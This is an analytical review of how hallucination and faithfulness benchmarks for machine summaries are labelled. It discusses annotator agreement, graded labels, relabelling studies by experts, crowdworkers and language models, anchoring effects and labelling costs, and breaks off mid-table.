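Bao and colleagues came from several universities and from Vectara, a company with a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often an automatic detector flags their summaries. They took their material from that leaderboard, choosing ten models from eight families. Most were the smallest in their family's latest generation, because people use cheap models more than expensive ones. The source passages came from older research collections, including XSum and FRANK. Some were written to trick a model, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

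Bao and colleagues saw little value in paying people to find errors that software already catches, so they ran five popular detectors and called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept the 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. In a pilot on 30 summaries, they found that many passages relied on European sports terms the annotators didn't know, and that others contradicted themselves. They removed these passages, and later some that contained stray captions and advertisements, which left 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages.

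Eleven people labelled the summaries. Roughly half were graduate students and half were machine learning engineers, and about half had published research on hallucination. Two or, usually, three of them read each summary with a tool that highlighted the passage sentences closest in meaning to any words they selected. They marked every suspicious span and gave it a label.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
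|---|---|---|
| Consistent | No marked span | |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept it | The summary calls *Finding Dory* a film, and the passage doesn't |
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, and people may differ | A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours" |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign | Someone who ate a pizza now threw it away |

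Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label on any of its spans, ranking the labels from best to worst as consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted. The order is a little odd because a questionable span, which may not be a hallucination at all, counts as worse than a benign span, which is one by definition. The scale combines how sure the annotator is that something is a hallucination with how much a reader would mind it, and a span can be high on one and low on the other.

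The line between benign and unwanted is also inconsistent in the paper's own examples. One passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries on 22 February 2020. The summary calls them cases "of the disease", and the annotators labelled this unwanted because the passage doesn't mention a disease. But under the paper's definitions, an addition that the passage doesn't contradict is unwanted only if it is neither inferable nor factual. This addition is factual, since the cases were of COVID-19, so benign would have been the better label, as it was for *Finding Dory*.

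### Agreement before and after discussion

Bao and colleagues measured agreement on whole summaries with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

In the preprint, which had 660 summaries, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) reported almost the same three agreement values but described the 0.679 as a two-way comparison, with consistent and benign merged. Under either description, agreement is highest when the doubtful labels are left out. The 0.749 presumably covers only summaries that annotators put at one end of the scale or the other, so it is weak evidence of how well they agree on the hard cases the benchmark is meant for.

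Even that figure overstates how much annotators agree on errors. If one annotator marks a wrong date in the first sentence and another marks a wrong name in the last, the worst-label rule gives the summary the label "unwanted" in both cases, and they count as agreeing.

In the first round the annotators worked alone, and alpha was sometimes as low as 0. In the second they discussed their disagreements, and alpha rose sharply. The published values therefore seem to describe agreement after discussion, and a new annotator working alone would probably agree less.

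Whether discussion led annotators to the truth or only made them conform depends on what they disagreed about. Finding unsupported details takes some searching. One summary put Sheryl Lee's return to *Twin Peaks* in 2017, while the passage said that she completed the work in 2016 and gave 2017 as the year of the revival. An annotator who missed this can check the passage again once a colleague points it out. Bao and colleagues attribute the low first-round agreement to such misses, which even experienced people make. Benign and questionable labels often can't be checked this way, because whether a reader would welcome an addition is a matter of opinion. A group that agrees on one may simply have settled on a convention.

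Bao and colleagues told annotators to keep their labels if they were confident. Some evidently did, since alpha was still only 0.582 on the scheme that includes questionable cases. This is some evidence that annotators weren't simply conforming. A breakdown of which labels changed in the second round would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't include one. If most changes had been from "consistent" to "unwanted" after someone pointed to a line in the passage, there would be a strong case for having annotators discuss their labels.

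In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) reused many of FaithBench's passages for their own benchmark, VeriGray, and listed four FaithBench labels that they considered wrong. FaithBench's annotators had agreed unanimously on two of these. In one, they all accepted a summary that said a passage was about the 2014 Booker Prize, although the passage said only that this was the prize's 46th year. This looks like a harmless addition that they all missed. In the other, the passage said that Turkey insisted a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changed this to Syrian airspace. All of FaithBench's annotators called this unwanted, while Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because of the word "its". FaithBench's annotators seem to have the better argument here, because the natural reading is that Turkey meant its own airspace. Four hand-picked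 cases can't show how often the labels are wrong, but they do show that a label can be questionable even when annotators agree unanimously after discussion. VeriGray went through two annotators, several reviews and five model judges, and Ding and colleagues still thank a colleague for correcting dozens of errors in it.

### Moving the cut-off

With four labels, anyone computing a hallucination rate has to decide which ones count as errors. Bao and colleagues published rates for three cut-offs. Ranks among the ten models are in brackets.

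| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |

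Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place when only unwanted hallucinations count and comes seventh when everything counts. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst span was labeled benign, meaning that it adds something the passage doesn't state but a reader would probably accept. Someone who wants a helpful summary might prefer these, but someone who needs an exact record of the passage would not.

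Each rate comes from 75 summaries, so its 95% margin of error is roughly 6 to 11 points, and many of the ranks are uncertain. GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by three summaries at the first cut-off and trails by four at the last. Claude's drop in rank is better supported. Claude and Llama-3.1-70B each had 36 summaries with an unwanted hallucination, but with every label included, Claude had 62 flagged summaries and Llama had 51. The preprint's smaller sample showed the same pattern. Claude's rate rose from 49% (fourth place) to 84% (seventh), and GPT-4o's rose from 39% to 66%.

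These percentages are not general hallucination rates, because the benchmark includes only passages for which the detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that the rates and rankings may not hold for all summaries. The selection also lowers the detectors' scores, since some of the detectors tested were among the five used to choose the summaries, and whenever detectors disagree at least one must be wrong. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on sound summaries) of 62%, where guessing gives 50%. For this test, Bao and colleagues chose to count questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as sound.

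VeriGray found a much lower error rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than FaithBench did on related material. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries and found that only 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences were unfaithful, the lowest share of any model. The newer GPT-5 had 6%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had 32%. VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences, so if errors were independent, 3% of sentences would correspond to about 14% of summaries, still far below FaithBench's 48%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of passages, the annotators and the definitions. Ding and colleagues dropped passages that were short relative to their summaries, and they didn't count a statement as unfaithful if outside knowledge supported it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first on VeriGray and seventh on FaithBench, although both benchmarks use human labels.

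### What grades keep and what they cost

The main argument for grades is that they preserve information. Readers can reduce the four labels to two at any cut-off, but they can't recover the four from a published "yes" or "no". A two-way label would have hidden the reason for Claude's fall in the ranking.

Grades can also help decide what people should check. Ding and colleagues divide faithful sentences into those that the document states more or less directly and those that follow from it by inference. They accepted only the sentences that GPT-5, with access to outside web pages, rated explicitly supported. More than 60% of sentences passed, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful, compared with about 15% in the whole benchmark. People could then spend their time on the rest.

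Four labels on a scale have three boundaries for annotators to disagree about, while two labels have only one. Bao and colleagues argue that the low agreement on questionable and benign cases shows how subjective such cases are and so justifies having the labels. Low agreement could equally mean that the labels are badly defined. To use "questionable" correctly, annotators have to predict whether other people would disagree, and those who are sure of the answer may not realise that others see it differently.

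Ding and colleagues tried to fix this with stricter definitions. Write $D$ for the document, $E$ for knowledge about the world and $s$ for a sentence of the summary. The sentence is "Out-Dependent" if the document alone doesn't imply it but the document and world knowledge together do:

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad (E \cup D) \vDash s$$

VeriGray's annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each Out-Dependent label, so another person can check their work. This is better than having them decide what a reader would welcome. One passage says that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The summary's sentence is Out-Dependent because checking it requires knowing that the winner of this golf competition receives a green jacket. About 9% of VeriGray's sentences got that label, and fewer than 1%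 were "Ambiguous", meaning that different readings lead to different labels.

But Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from $E$, so annotators still have to draw a boundary, now between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world. To a golfer, "wear a green jacket" may mean to win the Masters, in which case the document already supports the sentence.

Another option is to remove doubtful items from the benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and used four language models to check the human labels. Where a model disagreed with a label and three further model judges accepted its reasoning, the researchers examined the example themselves. Of these 344 examples, they judged 117 mislabelled (6.7% of the collection) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). Most of the ambiguous examples involved incomplete or indirect documents,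 or wording with more than one reading. Only a fifth involved outside knowledge, and a tenth involved rounding and numerical precision.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second to fifth of nine. Doubtful labels can therefore change a ranking, although the new ranking is also biased. The review covered only examples where a language model disagreed with the human label, so errors that the models shared with the annotators remained. Corrections could also only move labels towards a language model's verdict, which probably favours other language models. Seo and colleagues left the four checking models out of the comparison, but that doesn't remove the problem if related models make similar judgements.

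A more basic problem with grades is that somebody has to turn them into a score. Suppose an unwanted summary costs 1 point, a questionable one $w_q$ and a benign one $w_b$. From the FaithBench table, GPT-4o has 30 unwanted, 10 questionable and 10 benign summaries, and GPT-3.5-Turbo has 33, 7 and 6. GPT-4o has the better score if

$$30 + 10w_q + 10w_b < 33 + 7w_q + 6w_b, \quad \text{or} \quad 3w_q + 4w_b < 3$$

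GPT-4o wins when both weights are 0.4, but GPT-3.5-Turbo wins when both are 0.5. The labels don't determine which weights are right. Using a two-way cut-off is also a choice of weights, with each set to 0 or 1.

It may be better to record a claim's importance separately from its truth. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each claim has one label for its factuality at a stated date and another for its importance to the question. All six language models tested were worse at verifying claims that directly answered the question than supplementary ones, and this gap was not visible in a single overall score. Someone still has to choose how to weight claims by importance, but readers can see and change the weights.

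### One wrong part

A rule similar to FaithBench's worst-label rule applies within a sentence, because one wrong detail makes the whole sentence false. In one of FaithBench's examples, the passage says that goldfish weigh 1 pound and grow up to 30 centimetres long, while koi weigh up to 2 pounds and grow up to 2 metres long. The summary says that koi weigh 1 pound and can grow to 2 metres. The length is right, but the weight is the goldfish's, and FaithBench labels the sentence "unwanted".

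The rule is sound for judging whether a reader can rely on the sentence as written. It also catches errors in how correct facts fit together, which splitting a sentence into claims can hide. But it treats one wrong detail among ten like ten wrong details, and it makes a long summary more likely to fail than a short one of the same quality.

It also requires annotators to check every part, and there is reason to doubt that language models do. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a model judges a claim by its most prominent part alone. On existing benchmarks, the shortcut gives the right answer for unsupported claims. The researchers then built claims whose prominent part was supported but which failed on another part. Models that had scored well wrongly accepted these claims more often than ordinary unsupported ones, and this held across model families and sizes.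 The experiment was on models, but a person in a hurry could easily do the same.

When a whole text gets one label, a detector can also get credit for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. RAGAS, a tool that breaks a summary into claims before checking them, was the best detector on whole FaithBench summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 62%. When Bao and colleagues scored it sentence by sentence, its balanced accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. They suggest that it overlooks individual statements. It may also have flagged some bad summaries because of a sentence that was fine, which would still count as correct under the worst-label rule.

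### True but misleading

All these labels apply to text that appears in the summary. FaithBench's annotators could mark a dropped qualifier if it made a sentence false, as when "the Earth was believed flat" becomes "the Earth was flat", but they had nothing to mark if a whole fact was missing. For example, a summary of a drug trial could correctly report that patients improved but omit that patients on a placebo improved just as much. That summary would count as consistent because the source supports every sentence in it.

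Fact-checkers call such a statement a half-truth. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines it as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly alter its meaning. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government will provide them. Intention is hard to establish, and it is unclear what it would mean for a language model. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) instead defines a half-truth as an accurate statement that omits evidence that would make its implied conclusion much less plausible. One claim in its data is that utility bills are higher "under the Obama economy". Bills had risen, but the claim omits that electricity rates had risen faster under his predecessor, which undercuts the suggestion that Obama's policies were to blame.

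An annotator applying this test has to work out what the claim implies, find what it leaves out, and judge whether the missing facts would change a reader's mind. People can disagree at every step. Tang, Wang and Tung avoided part of the difficulty by starting from about 15,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated on a six-step scale. They merged "Mostly True" and "Half True" into a half-true class and the three lowest ratings into a false class.

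This merger is another cut-off, and it doesn't quite match the definition. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes PolitiFact's "Mostly False" as a label for statements that have an element of truth but ignore critical facts that would give a different impression. That is very close to a half-truth, yet these claims went into the false class. "Half True" covers statements that are only partially accurate, so the half-true class probably includes some claims that are partly wrong as well as misleading.

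With those labels, existing fact-checking systems had F1 scores of only 10% to 53% on half-truths in the test set. One of the stronger systems, HiSS, identified only 38% of half-truths. When Tang, Wang and Tung added a second step that inferred the claim's message and looked for omitted evidence against that message, HiSS identified 67%, but about 45% of the claims it then classified as half-true had another label.

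A language model, GPT-4o-mini, did much of the finer labelling in this dataset, including the implied message of each claim. Two people checked a sample of 100 messages, and the paper reports that they confirmed 92% to 99% of the model's approvals on four aspects of quality. These percentages don't show how many good messages the model rejected. Tang, Wang and Tung also acknowledge that a real claim may carry several messages or no clear one.

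Later work suggests that the difficulty is general. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes half-truths as a blind spot for automatic fact verification. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models given only a claim and its context could often recover how readers would interpret it, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when it did so by omission. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading omissions in news previews rarely change the topic but distort the perspective, so fixing one often means restoring context rather than rewriting the headline. An annotator who compares a preview with its article point by point would find the right subject and the right facts, and could miss the distortion.

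Annotators can't flag every omission as an error, because all summaries leave things out, and so does honest journalism. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorted omissions in news into eight types, such as leaving out background, comparisons or consequences. One type, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in fake news. So whether an omission is an error depends on what the reader will use the text for. The missing placebo result matters a lot to a doctor choosing a treatment, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know which company ran the trial.

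## Experts, crowdworkers and language models relabel the same items

Even when the labels are well chosen, annotators can overlook an error or flag a correct sentence. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by having other people, or language models, label the same items again. Several teams have done this with well-known benchmarks and found many labels that look wrong. The number depended on who relabelled the items, which items the team chose, and whether the reviewers could see someone else's verdict.

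### Crowdworkers and experts on the same summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) was an early comparison of crowdworkers and experts. It covered 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on consistency with the article, coherence, fluency and relevance. The workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks to take part. The experts had written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in a senior thesis.

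Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts, so the crowdworkers seemed slightly more reliable. But when Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero. The experts gave most systems average consistency scores near five, and scores that hardly vary weaken any correlation. Still, two groups measuring the same thing should have agreed more closely.

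One summary about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover was accurate but clumsy, and ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd generally gave similar scores on all four scales, and Fabbri and colleagues suspect that workers formed one overall impression that influenced every rating. That would also explain why the workers agreed with one another but not with the experts.

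In a second round, the experts rechecked scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see one another's first scores, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull the new scores towards the earlier average.

### Relabelling four benchmark datasets

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) drew 160 items from each of four datasets in the *TRUE* benchmark, which labels each text as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The datasets were XSum (summaries), BEGIN (dialogue replies), VitaminC (claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia) and PAWS (sentences paired with reworded versions that may or may not mean the same).

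They first had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, judge each item with four differently worded prompts, and averaged the results into one verdict. Where this verdict contradicted the original label, two experts judged the item independently without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements. The corrected gold standard kept the original label where it matched the models' verdict and used the experts' decision elsewhere.

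| Dataset | Models contradicted the label | Label wrong, according to the experts | Share of contradicted labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These percentages work out to 84 wrong labels among 640 items, or 13%. Because the samples are small, Nahum and colleagues also calculated the lower end of a 95% interval for each full dataset. These lower bounds range from 3.0% for PAWS to 15.8% for BEGIN.

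Some of the errors are obvious. In one PAWS item, the source says that David was born "with his twin Charles" and the rewording has "his twin father Charles", but the pair was originally labeled a paraphrase. Other errors are less clear. In a BEGIN item, the passage says that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply, "She is the nominee in 2016", was originally labeled "inconsistent". The experts reasonably changed that label, though an annotator might have objected to the present tense or to "she", since the reply doesn't name Clinton.

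Reported agreement on the original labels was about 0.7 for XSum, BEGIN and VitaminC, but the experts found error rates from 8% to 21% in these datasets. High agreement in the original annotation did not predict how many labels the experts would find wrong.

The experts kept the original label in 98 of the 182 cases where the models contradicted it. The models' confidence helped to identify which labels were wrong. When the averaged probability behind the models' verdict was above 95%, more than two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong.

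Three crowdworkers also labelled 100 items from each dataset. Fleiss's kappa was 0.07, and the votes look much like guesses. About 69% of their labels were "consistent". The workers were unanimous on 41% of items, compared with the 36% expected if each had picked "consistent" at random 69% of the time. Of the items that all three called consistent, 38% were inconsistent under both the original and the corrected labels.

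This happened after Nahum and colleagues had rejected 1,163 submissions and accepted 1,200. Workers had to explain each answer, and most rejections were for copied or meaningless explanations. But the entry requirements were low (50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate), and the workers had no training for the task. The researchers say they deliberately studied ordinary crowdworkers. Their result doesn't apply to trained and tested crowdworkers like those in FRANK.

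The two experts started with a kappa of 0.49 and reached 0.85 after discussion. They judged mostly hard cases, since the models rarely disagreed with the label on easy ones. In 69% of the changes during the discussion, an expert moved from "consistent" to "inconsistent", which suggests that one had often found an error the other had missed. On the disputed items, the crowdworkers' kappa was −0.004. The paper reports the experts' agreement on 222 items, but its rates of contradicted labels imply about 182, and it doesn't explain the difference.

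Nahum and colleagues also compare agreement among the models with agreement among the experts, but this comparison is weak. GPT-4's kappa of 0.71 measures agreement among its own verdicts under four prompts, which is like asking one person the same question four times. The kappa among four different models was 0.52.

### What a review of disputed items leaves out

The corrected labels changed the ranking of nine models. The next table shows each model's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranks are in brackets.

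| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 (3) | 0.93 (1) |
| DeBERTa, pretrained on inference | 0.93 (1) | 0.91 (2) |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 (6) | 0.91 (3) |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 (4) | 0.91 (4) |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.75 (7) | 0.86 (6) |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 (2) | 0.80 (8) |

Nahum and colleagues trained two versions of DeBERTa, a small model, on other items from the same datasets. One version had already been trained to decide whether one text implies another. Both scored slightly lower against the corrected labels than against the original ones, while every large language model scored higher. The researchers attribute the drop to the trained models having learned the original annotators' mistakes. Among items whose label the experts changed, 58% were consistent under the new label, but DeBERTa classified only 36% of them as consistent.

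That is plausible, but as in the review by Seo and colleagues, the experts saw only labels that language models had contradicted. The joint accuracy of GPT-4 and PaLM2 could therefore only rise or stay the same, and it rose from 72% (458 of 640 items) to 85% (542 of 640). If DeBERTa contradicted a wrong label that GPT-4 and PaLM2 accepted, no expert saw the item, and DeBERTa was still marked wrong.

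The hidden errors are in the 458 items where the models and the original label agreed. If the models and the label were both wrong in 5% of these (23 items), the share of wrong labels would be 17% instead of 13%, and the two models' true accuracy would be 81% instead of 85%. If both were wrong in 10%, the figures would be 20% and 78%. The models' whole gain would disappear if both were wrong in 84 of these items (18%). So the finding that the old labels underrated GPT-4 and PaLM2 is fairly secure, but the size of the gain is less certain, and the new ranking is less certain still because the selection treats the models unequally.

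The researchers could have improved the design considerably by mixing a random sample of undisputed items into the experts' pile. If the experts had checked 100 of these and found no errors, the error rate among undisputed items would almost certainly be below about 3%. Mixing the items would also have kept the experts from knowing which ones were in dispute.

The experts were two of the paper's authors. They didn't know where each verdict came from, so they couldn't deliberately favour the models. But they applied their own understanding of consistency to datasets that other people had labelled under different instructions, so some of the 84 "errors" may be differences in standards. They disagreed on about a quarter of the items before discussing them, and another pair of experts might have settled some of those cases differently.

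### Reviewers who see a model's suggestions

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes another relabelling project, in which reviewers worked directly from a model's suggestions. The team started from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with a summary. They took 1,150 summaries labelled inconsistent and 500 labelled consistent, and rewrote the explanations as lists of separate errors. In a sample of 655 errors, they could use about a quarter of the original descriptions unchanged, and 3% described something that wasn't an error.

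They then asked GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, accepting that many would be false alarms, and checked the suggestions themselves. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131, an increase of 31%. Of the 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. They also removed 181 items because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right. One summary said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the International Space Station, when the article said only that "the time came for his departure". Another called an accident "serious" because the injured had needed hospital treatment. Only 284 of the 500 summaries first labelled consistent stayed in the benchmark with that label.

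Other errors probably remain undetected. GPT-4o was later one of the models tested on the finished benchmark, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that it missed. In 102 of them, the summary had added something true that the article didn't say, such as the name of the asteroid on which a Japanese spacecraft landed. When people replaced such details with similar but false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of them. GPT-4o thus tends to accept an unsupported detail if it matches a fact the model has learned. The same model proposed the new errors, so its suggestions probably left out many additions of this kind. A human annotator who happens to know the fact may also accept it.

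GPT-4o's best F1 score in the test was 0.59, against 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though GPT-4o's own suggestions went into the gold standard. This selection effect may still have raised GPT-4o's score.

Only one person, an author of the paper, reviewed each summary, except in a sample of 150 that two people reviewed. Their kappa was 0.73. It measures how well they agreed on whether GPT-4o's suggestions were right, which is easier than finding errors unaided, and it doesn't cover errors that GPT-4o missed.

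Reviewers may also accept a suggestion because they saw it before making their own judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A confident explanation with a quotation could be a strong anchor. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used a design in which this risk is high, and its published results allow a rough check for it.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 1,600 SummEval summaries and 235 summaries from QAGS-C, another dataset in *TRUE*. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found, or answered "none". When the original label and the two models didn't all agree, two of the researchers adjudicated with access to the original label and both models' reasons and quotations. The two researchers had no shared definition of a hallucination and no earlier experience with the task. They adjudicated all 41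 disputed items in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases.

| What the models had provided | Cases | Final label "hallucinated" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one quoted an error | 101 | 94 (93%) |
| Neither quoted an error | 40 | 13 (33%) |

In all 40 cases in the second row, the original label was "hallucinated". The adjudicators usually rejected that label when no quotation supported it. They almost always found a hallucination when they saw a quotation, even if the other model had found nothing.

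Two explanations fit the high rate of acceptance equally well. The models may have been mostly right, and the original annotators may have overlooked errors that are easy to confirm once someone has pointed to them. Anchoring would produce the same numbers. SummEval's scoring rule also helps explain why the original label was rejected when neither model found an error. *TRUE* required top scores from all three experts, so some of the other labels never recorded a definite error.

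When the two adjudicators couldn't agree on a case, Atasoy and colleagues settled it by a vote among the original label, the two models' labels and the two adjudicators' labels. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so the models won whenever they agreed with each other. The adjudicators initially disagreed on about 22 of the 141 cases and settled some of these by discussion, so the vote decided at most a small share of the results.

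After adjudication, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The SummEval gains were smaller and depend on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed disputed items would have had similar results to the first 100. As in the study by Nahum and colleagues, nobody checked the items where the models agreed with the label.

The experts in that earlier study, who saw no one's verdict, sided with the models in 46% of disputes. In the 2026 study, the figure was 83% when both models disagreed with the label. Anchoring may explain part of the difference, but the models in the 2026 study were much newer, the datasets were different, and agreement between two models is stronger evidence than an averaged verdict. None of these studies tested for anchoring directly by randomly assigning only some reviewers to see the model's reasons. Such a test could also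 include a few invented errors with convincing explanations, to see how many the reviewers accept. In the meantime, adjudicators could record a verdict before and after they see the model's reasons. They would still benefit from having errors pointed out, and the two verdicts would show how often the reasons changed someone's mind.

### Skill at labelling and knowledge of the subject

All the experts described so far were experts in the labelling task. They knew the guidelines and had experience of research on language or AI, but had no special knowledge of the topics, such as manhole covers or space stations. They didn't need it because they had the source text in front of them, but they did need patience and an eye for small differences in wording.

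*LongEval* (2023), a study of how people judge long summaries, tested annotators on summaries in which the researchers had inserted errors, so the right answers were known in advance. Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master's" qualification were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Guessing would give about 50% if the two answers were equally common. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

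Judging whether a specialist answer is true takes different abilities. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recruited 484 people from 32 fields, each with formal education and at least three years of work in their field. These experts wrote 2,177 challenging questions, then judged the answers that systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat gave to the questions they had written. Among other things, they rated whether every word of each sentence was correct, on a scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect".

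The specialists called just over half of the sentences definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be very confident about a fact in a short time. The questions may also have been hard for the specialists who asked them, because the instructions invited questions they were curious about, and they probably didn't know the answers yet. Some may therefore have been searching for evidence like anyone else, though with a better idea of where to look and which sources to trust.

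Only one specialist judged each answer, so the dataset can't show how often two specialists would agree. The researchers checked 60 questions each in engineering and medicine, where they consider themselves experts, and agreed with most kinds of label more than 85% of the time. But they could see each label when deciding whether they agreed with it, which may again have anchored their judgments. In many fields, more than 85% of sentences were labelled correct, so a checker who accepted every sentence as correct would also have agreed with the labels often.

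Malaviya and colleagues then used these single labels to test an automatic fact-checker, FActScore. Its F1 score was 0.92 on true sentences and only 0.12 on false ones. However, they counted a sentence as false unless the specialist had called it probably or definitely correct. If the specialist marked a true sentence "unsure", FActScore was therefore marked wrong for accepting it. Some of the low score on false sentences must come from FActScore's own mistakes, but nobody can tell how much without a second specialist's labels.

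Malaviya and colleagues also cite a study of long answers by Xu and colleagues (2023), in which experts did the judging too. Xu and colleagues emphasise that evaluators should look at several aspects of an answer, not only its accuracy. A specialist can recognise that an answer is useful or complete, which is hard for a careful reader from outside the field.

Subject knowledge and annotation experience cannot replace each other. A cardiologist may know that a dose is wrong but skim past a misquoted date, and an experienced annotator may do the reverse. Measuring this would require giving the same errors, with the right answers established beforehand, to specialists without labelling practice and to practised annotators without the subject knowledge. None of these studies did that. The repeat of the definitions study, which brought in annotators from the relevant fields, came closest, but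 it measured only agreement.

### What a label costs

Few papers state what their labels cost, and the published figures cover different amounts of work. *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark of machine summaries, used crowdworkers who had correctly answered all ten questions on an English comprehension test. It paid them 50% more than the average American minimum wage, and the labels cost over $30,000 in total. The per-unit costs below are calculated from the published totals or hourly rates.

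| Study | Who labelled | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | GPT-4 | Under $0.01 per label |
| Nahum and colleagues | Lightly screened crowdworkers | $0.48 per label, $1.43 per item with three labels |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Subject specialists | $3.46 per answer, about $0.60 per sentence |
| *UniSumEval* | Tested crowdworkers | About $15 per summary |

The specialists' work looks surprisingly cheap. They earned $15 an hour, not much more than the $12 paid to the SummEval crowdworkers. They spent about 14 minutes on each answer, judging about six sentences on several qualities and correcting the text. They were volunteers from an online platform, and the work would cost more in fields with fewer willing specialists. *UniSumEval* is the most expensive per text partly because its labels cover three qualities of each summary in detail.

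Nahum and colleagues estimate that language models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human annotators. That is about right for their own figures, but the $572 they paid the crowd is a poor measure of what good human labels cost, because the crowd's labels were barely better than guesses. The $572 also excludes the researchers' time. They reviewed all 2,363 submissions by hand over about five rounds. At one minute each, that comes to 39 hours, about the combined time two experts would have needed to each label all 400 items at the workers' pace of three minutes an item.

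## Confident wording and the errors annotators pass

How many errors an annotator catches also depends on how the text is worded. An annotator may look up a claim that a chatbot makes hesitantly but pass the same claim when it is stated confidently. Experiments from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old, measured this effect, and later work disputes some of their findings.

### The same requests in different tones

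Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 1,500 responses from five language models that summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to respond cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, or authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well. Others asked for simple or complex language, and the baseline prompts had no such instruction.

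Crowdworkers marked each response for seven kinds of error, including factual errors, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues then carefully labelled 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
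|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
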